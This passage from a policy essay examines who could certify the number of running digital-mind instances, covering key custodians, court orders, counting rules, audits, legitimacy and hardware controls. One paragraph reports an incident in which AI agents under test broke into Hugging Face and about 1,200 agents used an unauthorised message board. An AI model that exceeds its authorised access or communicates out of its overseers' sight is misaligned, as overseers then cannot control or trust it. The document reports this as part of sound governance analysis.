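Allied states can act together, so the rule has to apply to groups of states as well. Suppose two custodians are in the United States and one each in Britain, Australia, Switzerland, Brazil and India. No single state can reach more than two, but the United States, Britain and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance, the Five Eyes, and together they can reach four. They could forge a signature or block one, because only three custodians would remain. Moving the Australian custodian to Indonesia would reduce the number the alliance can reach to three.

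If seven custodians were split between two rival alliances, one alliance would always have at least four, enough to forge a signature. The registry therefore needs at least three groups that are unlikely to cooperate, for example with three custodians in one group and two in each of the others. Any two of those groups could still forge a signature together. No placement prevents that, so the choice depends on a political judgment about who might work with whom.

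Counting *k* also requires knowing more than where each custodian is located. A Swiss university may keep its share on a server that an American company runs, and its key officer may have family in China. The registry should count that custodian under every state that could effectively pressure it. It should also check that each custodian holds only a share. If seven custodians each keep a full backup of the key, a government has to compel only one of them, and adding custodians increases the risk.

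#### What placement can't fix

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If every new chip certificate needs the chipmaker's signature as well as the custodians', the U.S. government can stop certification with one order to the chipmaker, wherever the custodians are.

If the chipmaker stopped signing trusted-version and revocation lists, a quorum of custodians could be allowed to extend the last ones for, say, 90 days, so that existing machines kept passing attestation while the registry looked for a solution. The extension should be short because the extended lists would not include newly discovered flaws.

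When Intel keeps a copy of a chip's secret, the quorum is effectively one. The registry should therefore require chips whose maker keeps no copy before it spends much on placing custodians around the world.

### Orders that custodians should obey

Key holders should obey some court orders. Suppose a court hears evidence that an owner has extracted a chip key and is using it to report four instances on a machine that runs forty. The chipmaker doesn't want to revoke the chip because the owner is a large customer. By ordering the revocation, a judge would protect everyone who relies on the registry. If key holders could ignore every court, the people they wronged, including honest owners whose machines they revoked, would have no remedy.

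The British government says that it needs secret powers to investigate terrorism and child abuse, and that it uses them only when necessary. Investigators may have a good reason for secrecy while they are watching a suspect. That reason is much weaker for attestation, because a false signature misleads every party that relies on it, and most of those parties are not suspects.

The difficulty is that a mechanism for obeying good orders will also carry out bad ones. A government could order the revocation of a rival's machines and call it law enforcement. Custodians can limit the harm by accepting only certain kinds of order and carrying them out in the open:

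1. The custodians announce in advance that they will consider lawful orders to revoke, and that they will contest any order to sign a statement they believe to be false.
2. Each revocation made under an order carries a public entry with the chip, the court, the date and the legal ground. If a court has sealed the details, the entry contains a hash of the order and a date by which the custodians will ask the court to release it.
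3. Three of the seven custodians can suspend a chip for 14 days. The suspension lapses unless four confirm it.
4. The owner can use those 14 days to reply, and an inspector can visit the machine.

The temporary suspension is a compromise between speed and safety. A state that can compel three custodians could interrupt an honest owner's certification for two weeks, but it would need a fourth to make the revocation permanent. The rules would have to stop those three custodians from repeatedly suspending the same chip on the same grounds.

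This process also lets a custodian offer a court something narrower than the key. Levison's offer of one customer's data came late, and the prosecutors didn't accept it. A custodian with a tested procedure for revoking a single chip can argue that the court doesn't need the key.

Custodians should settle with their lawyers beforehand who will receive an order, who may see it and how far they will appeal. Some organisations publish a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it when one arrives. Its legality is doubtful, since a court might treat the silence as a forbidden disclosure. One certificate authority told Soghoian and Stamm that its contingency plans for court orders included a switch to wipe its data centre. If one of seven custodians lost its share, the other six could go on signing. But a custodian who destroyed a share after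 receiving a valid order could go to prison, so it is safer to ensure that no single custodian holds anything worth seizing than to rely on custodians to take that risk.

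## Choosing who may certify how many instances of a mind are running

Someone has to run the registry and sign its count certificates, and it need not be anyone who holds a root key. The signer vouches for more than the keys can show. Suppose a certificate states that no more than 100 instances of a mind ran on an owner's machines in March. It makes five claims:

1. The machines' chips are genuine.
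2. The machines ran the declared software, here the approved hosting program with its limit of four.
3. The owner's list of 25 machines leaves none out.
4. The program counted by the agreed rule for what is one mind.
5. The certificate has legal effect, so a court or a ministry will act on it.

The attestation reports that a root key backs can support only the claims about chips and software. Better custody of the key does not help show that no machines are missing from the count. People have to establish that by searching buildings and sales records. How to count instances is a moral and political question, and only a law, a treaty or a contract can give the certificate legal effect.

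### What counts as one mind

Suppose a company runs one set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on 1,000 servers. Each server holds 32 conversations at once. The company is running:

- 1 mind, if a mind is a set of weights
- 1,000 minds, if a mind is a loaded copy of the weights
- 32,000 minds, if each conversation is a mind.

The registry has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 25 machines hold at most 100 loaded copies, but if each copy handles 32 conversations, they run up to 3,200 conversations. A certificate that is correct under a rule that counts copies would be wrong by a factor of 32 under a rule that counts conversations, and the attestation reports would be identical.

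*How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) explains why the hardware doesn't settle how many minds are running. A cluster of graphics processors often interweaves the computations for many chat responses. Suppose the computation behind one response would produce a conscious mind if it ran alone. It is unclear how to interpret that computation when the processors interweave it with 31 others, because no part of the machine is dedicated to one conversation.

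*The Universe of Minds* (2014) offers an argument for the largest number. Copies of a mind immediately start to have different experiences, so they soon differ as twins do. On that view, 32 conversations with different people are 32 minds. But under the same argument, knowing one unique fact is enough to distinguish two minds. Applied strictly, that standard would count a conversation as a new mind every time somebody told it something. A usable rule also needs a criterion for what makes a mind the same one from minute to minute.

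*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers tying individuals to particular hardware, which gives 1,000 individuals here, but this makes it hard to decide how to treat a server that runs several models. Counting the machines' basic operations instead avoids the question of identity, but somebody still has to decide what a given number of operations means, and estimates depend heavily on how busy the machines are.

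Limiting operations instead of instances would help the registry detect owners who speed up their instances. An owner who may run only 100 instances could run them ten times as fast and get ten times the work out of them, which a count of instances would not reveal.

The rule must also specify whether the limit applies to the number running at any one moment or to the total over the whole period. If each of the 32,000 conversations lasts ten minutes and another then takes its place, the company runs about 138 million in a 30-day month.

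Whoever approves the hosting program could decide what counts as an instance without telling anyone. The program could limit how many copies of the weights are loaded or how many conversations are running. The difference might be one line of code, and most people know the program only by its hash. The registry should therefore publish the rule in plain language and have somebody compare it with the code before anyone approves the hash.

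### Why the number matters

Nobody has shown that any existing AI system is a mind. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on computer systems capable of subjective experience, and the median expert gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle. The experts gave a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Many expected these systems' collective capacity for welfare to grow quickly once the first one existed.

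If digital minds come to exist, their number will be politically important because they will be easy to copy. In *Sharing the world with digital minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) discuss mass-produced minds that could together gain vast benefits from relatively few resources, and so have extremely strong claims to resources and influence.

Suppose a small country shares $1 billion a year equally among 10,000 residents, who get $100,000 each. One resident is a digital mind and makes 90,000 copies of itself. If every copy has an equal claim, each share falls to $10,000, and the original and its copies together collect about $900 million.

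The copies could also win any election. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that current human norms may not suit a society with digital minds, and one person, one vote is an example. The country could give a mind and all its copies one vote to share. Nobody would then gain votes by copying, but the registry would have to trace every instance's ancestry, and copies that had lived apart for twenty years would have to agree on how to vote.

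Payments or votes for each instance also give whoever collects them a reason to invent instances, whereas a limit gives owners a reason to hide them. A certificate that no more than 100 instances ran doesn't rule out invented ones, so the registry would also need to certify a minimum.

A minimum is easier to certify than a maximum in one respect, because undeclared machines can only raise the true total and so can't make a certified minimum false. However, the hosting program would have to report how many instances were running as well as enforce a ceiling. The counting rule would also matter more, since an operator might claim 32 payments for one server with 32 conversations.

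A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas: that a single digital mind might turn resources into well-being better than any human, and that a great many minds might collectively outweigh humans. The registry's count helps only with the second idea. It wouldn't show whether one mind had as strong a claim as a thousand people.

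### Checking the list and looking for what is missing

An inspector can test an owner's list by examining a random sample of the chips on it. Suppose a company lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them report falsely, perhaps because the company has extracted their keys. Each chip the inspector picks has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that 300 chips picked at random are all sound is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

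so the inspector finds at least one false chip with a probability of about 95%. The length of the list hardly affects this result, so 300 checks would work nearly as well for a million chips.

Small frauds are harder to find. If 0.1% of the chips report falsely, an inspector who makes 300 checks has only about a 26% chance of finding one, and would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every false chip. If the examination catches only half of them, the original 95% falls to about 78%. The inspector must also choose the sample after the company has fixed its list, and give no warning. Otherwise the company could replace the false chips before the visit.

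The inspector learns nothing about unlisted chips by sampling the list. If the company keeps another 5,000 chips in a warehouse it never declared, the inspector could examine all 100,000 on the list and find nothing wrong.

Finding the warehouse takes other evidence, such as sales records, customs forms, electricity bills and tips from employees. If chipmakers' records show that the company bought 105,000 chips, it has to account for the missing 5,000. Some may have broken, and the company may have sold others. But if it bought the 5,000 second-hand through another firm, the chipmakers' records would not show a discrepancy.

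### How people count instances now

AI companies already count running copies, but they call them agents and don't claim they are minds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. That is the company's own figure, and there seems to be no outside count to compare it with. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar problem in judging how far companies have automated AI research, because almost all the evidence comes from their own patchy, voluntary releases.

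Outsiders counted AI agents after an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which measures AI capabilities, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Each agent was in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

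This count is more independent than Anthropic's, but narrower. It covers only agents that used the board from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant to the incident, rather than everything OpenAI was running. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

The figures 30,000 and 1,200 aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Even the term "agent" has no agreed definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents, combines elements of existing definitions without choosing between them.

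### What the new audit laws let auditors do

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

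The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can require it to read documents on the developer's premises without making copies or taking notes.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. If an auditor did count instances, the developer could therefore try to withhold the number as a trade secret.

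The Act doesn't require anyone to count instances. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, and one of these is to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself. If a developer promised in its framework to run no more than 30,000 copies internally, the auditor could check whether it kept that promise, and the Act would forbid a materially false statement about it. But the developer doesn't have to make such a promise.

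The Act might also not apply to the registry's owner at all. A company that only runs a mind somebody else trained doesn't count as a developer. A national laboratory appears to fall outside the Act too, because the Act's definition of a "person" covers only individuals, companies and other non-governmental groups.

California passed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first covers the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that set up a process for auditors to enrol with a state agency and set minimum standards for audits under other state laws. A draft from March 2026 also banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Such rules can make an auditor more trustworthy, but they don't by themselves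 entitle the auditor to read a developer's logs or enter its data centres.

The other law, SB 813, requires the same agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one. A registry could use the designations to find competent inspectors, but it would need another law or a contract to make developers admit them.

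### Tests of a certifier's right to decide

A count of running instances could determine whether an owner may start another machine or how much income a group of minds receives. The people it affects will need a reason to accept the certifier's authority even when they dislike the number.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have a right to make rules. They argue that the consent of states isn't enough, because many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They also think it unrealistic to demand worldwide democracy, since there is no global political community to vote. Their own standard lies between these positions. Applied to a certifier, it gives five tests:

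| Test | Question about the certifier |
|---|---|
| Consent | Do democratic states that respect rights continue to agree to its role? |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid persistent violations of the most basic human rights? |
| Comparative benefit | Is there no feasible alternative that would do the job much better? |
| Integrity | Does it follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals? |
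| Openness to outside checking | Can critics get the information they need and challenge its standards as well as its results? |

Buchanan and Keohane argue that a body that fails one of the tests in the middle three rows may still be legitimate if it does valuable work and the alternatives are worse. They give openness a special role because outsiders often can't see directly whether a body is effective or honest, but can see whether it answers their questions. If it refuses, they have good reason to suspect it.

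They designed the standard for institutions that states set up, but some candidates for certifying a count are private. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what legitimacy requires depends partly on which communities have to accept an institution's authority. For a count of minds, these would include the owners, rival governments and everyone whose votes or income the count affects, and might include the minds themselves.

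Buchanan and Keohane worry that democratic governments neglect the interests of foreigners. Digital minds would be in a foreigner's position everywhere until some country made them citizens. The test of moral acceptability also refers to *human* rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. If digital minds have similar rights, a certifier might contribute to a grave injustice by reporting 104 instances where the law allows 100, because the owner might delete four to comply. The law could reduce this danger by making the owner pause and preserve the extra instances until a court decides what should happen to them.

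### The candidates

#### The chipmaker

A chipmaker already knows which of its chips are genuine and how many it has made, so it could certify instance counts cheaply and without giving its production records to another body.

But a chipmaker would be certifying its own customers. It already has most of the four powers of a root holder, so if it also signed the count, it could supply both false evidence and the verdict based on it. And skill in making processors does not give Intel or Nvidia the authority to decide what counts as a mind. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. Giving the count to chipmakers because they hold the keys would be an example.

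#### The developer

The company that trained a mind and runs it has records of every server and conversation. It can immediately produce a detailed count under any of the counting rules, which no other candidate can do today. It also understands the software well enough to explain where one instance ends and another begins.

When the developer owns the machines, however, it would be certifying itself. Critics could test its integrity only by reading its logs, which it has commercial reasons to keep private. It also can't count the copies that other people run if it has published the weights or a thief has stolen them.

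#### A licensed auditor

An auditor can compare many developers and has a professional reputation to lose. If a state withdraws its licence, the auditor's clients can hire another and no machine stops working. The threat of removal is therefore about as effective against auditors as against web certificate authorities, and far more effective than against chipmakers.

The main worry is that auditors depend on the companies they examine. Even if no fee depends on the result, a lenient auditor may get more business. A registry could address this by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a levy on all owners. Giving a private firm the power to search buildings its client has not disclosed would be harder. Without that power, an auditor can check the machines on a list but can't tell whether the list is complete.

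#### A national registry

A government agency could have the power to demand sales records from chipmakers and electricity records from utilities, search premises with a warrant, and prosecute owners who hide machines. It can also give a certificate legal effect within the country. In a democracy, it has a better claim to the public's consent than any company does, and voters can change the counting rule through their representatives.

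A national registry is probably the best candidate when the owner is an ordinary company, but it is a poor one when the owner is the government or a company the government wants to protect, because a state can pressure its own agency more easily than it can pressure custodians. The registry's powers also end at the border, and an owner can send a copy of a mind to another country as easily as any other file. National registries could exchange lists, provided they used the same counting rule.

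#### An international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors of many nationalities measure it, take samples and put seals on equipment. Rival states can accept the IAEA's findings when they wouldn't accept each other's. A similar inspectorate for digital minds would be most useful in the case of the national laboratory, where foreign governments have little reason to trust a registry that answers to the laboratory's own government.

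The IAEA also has long experience of incomplete lists. Until the early 1990s its inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared, and Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme despite the inspections. The agency later got wider access in countries that agreed to it, and it can take swabs that reveal traces of uranium at a site supposed to have none. Running minds leaves no such trace, and from outside a server with forty instances may look like one with four.

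The inspectorate would depend on states letting it in. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, it could be legitimate without dictatorships' consent, but it still couldn't count the minds in their data centres if they refused it entry. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002. Powerful members might also get gentler treatment. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

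#### A body in which digital minds are represented

Digital minds would have the most at stake in the count, since it could affect their income, their votes or their survival. If they had seats on the certifying body, they could challenge a counting rule that ignored some of them. They might also know of instances that an owner had left off the list. Giving them seats would partly correct the neglect of outsiders that Buchanan and Keohane find in democratic governments.

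Somebody must decide which systems are minds, and how many there are, before the minds can choose representatives. An owner could try to pack the representative body by copying a mind or by training one to support the owner's interests. A fixed number of seats would remove the advantage of copying, but an owner could still train a mind to be loyal, and might still control whether a representative kept running.

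As long as it is doubtful that any digital minds exist, the body could appoint human guardians to argue for them. Guardians would be less authentic representatives than the minds themselves, but an owner couldn't reprogram or delete them. If the evidence for digital minds grew stronger, the body could replace some of the guardians with digital minds running on machines that no interested owner controlled.

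### Dividing the certificate and controlling the rule

None of these candidates can easily support all five claims, so different bodies could sign for different ones. The chipmaker would certify the chips, and an auditor would check the hosting program. A national registry would vouch that no machines were missing from the list, joined by foreign inspectors where the government owned the machines. A public body that included guardians for the minds would publish the counting rule, and legislation would set the consequences of a certificate. If somebody later found an undeclared warehouse, it would be clear whose claim had failed, and the evidence about the listed chips could still stand.

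The counting rule will need revision as people learn more about minds, and anyone who can change it without others' agreement can defeat the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could be used to share this power. Each AI chip would sit beside a second processor in an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The second processor would monitor the chip and enforce rules that the processor's controllers could update.

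*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same project, describes how states could control the rules together. The devices would accept new rules or firmware only if all the participants in an agreement, or a large fraction of them, had signed the change. With twelve states and a threshold of nine, for example, eight states together could not raise the limit on a machine from four instances to forty. A higher threshold would also make it easier to block an urgent firmware repair.

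Custodians of a chipmaker's split root key control who can vouch for a chip, whereas these states would control what the chip allows. The rule would also constrain undeclared chips. If every chip were limited to four instances, a hidden warehouse of 5,000 chips could run at most 20,000. The registry could then use production figures to estimate an upper limit on hidden instances without finding the warehouse.

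The estimate would not cover older chips without the device, or chips whose enclosures an owner had defeated. A state that can make its own AI chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the device, though this would give the other states time to react. *International Security Applications* accepts that states would probably still need to track chips to some degree, but suggests that a mature agreement might let most AI computing go largely untracked and uninspected. Such limited tracking might be enough for a registry that only limited the instances on each chip, but a registry that limited the total would still need a count of all the chips.
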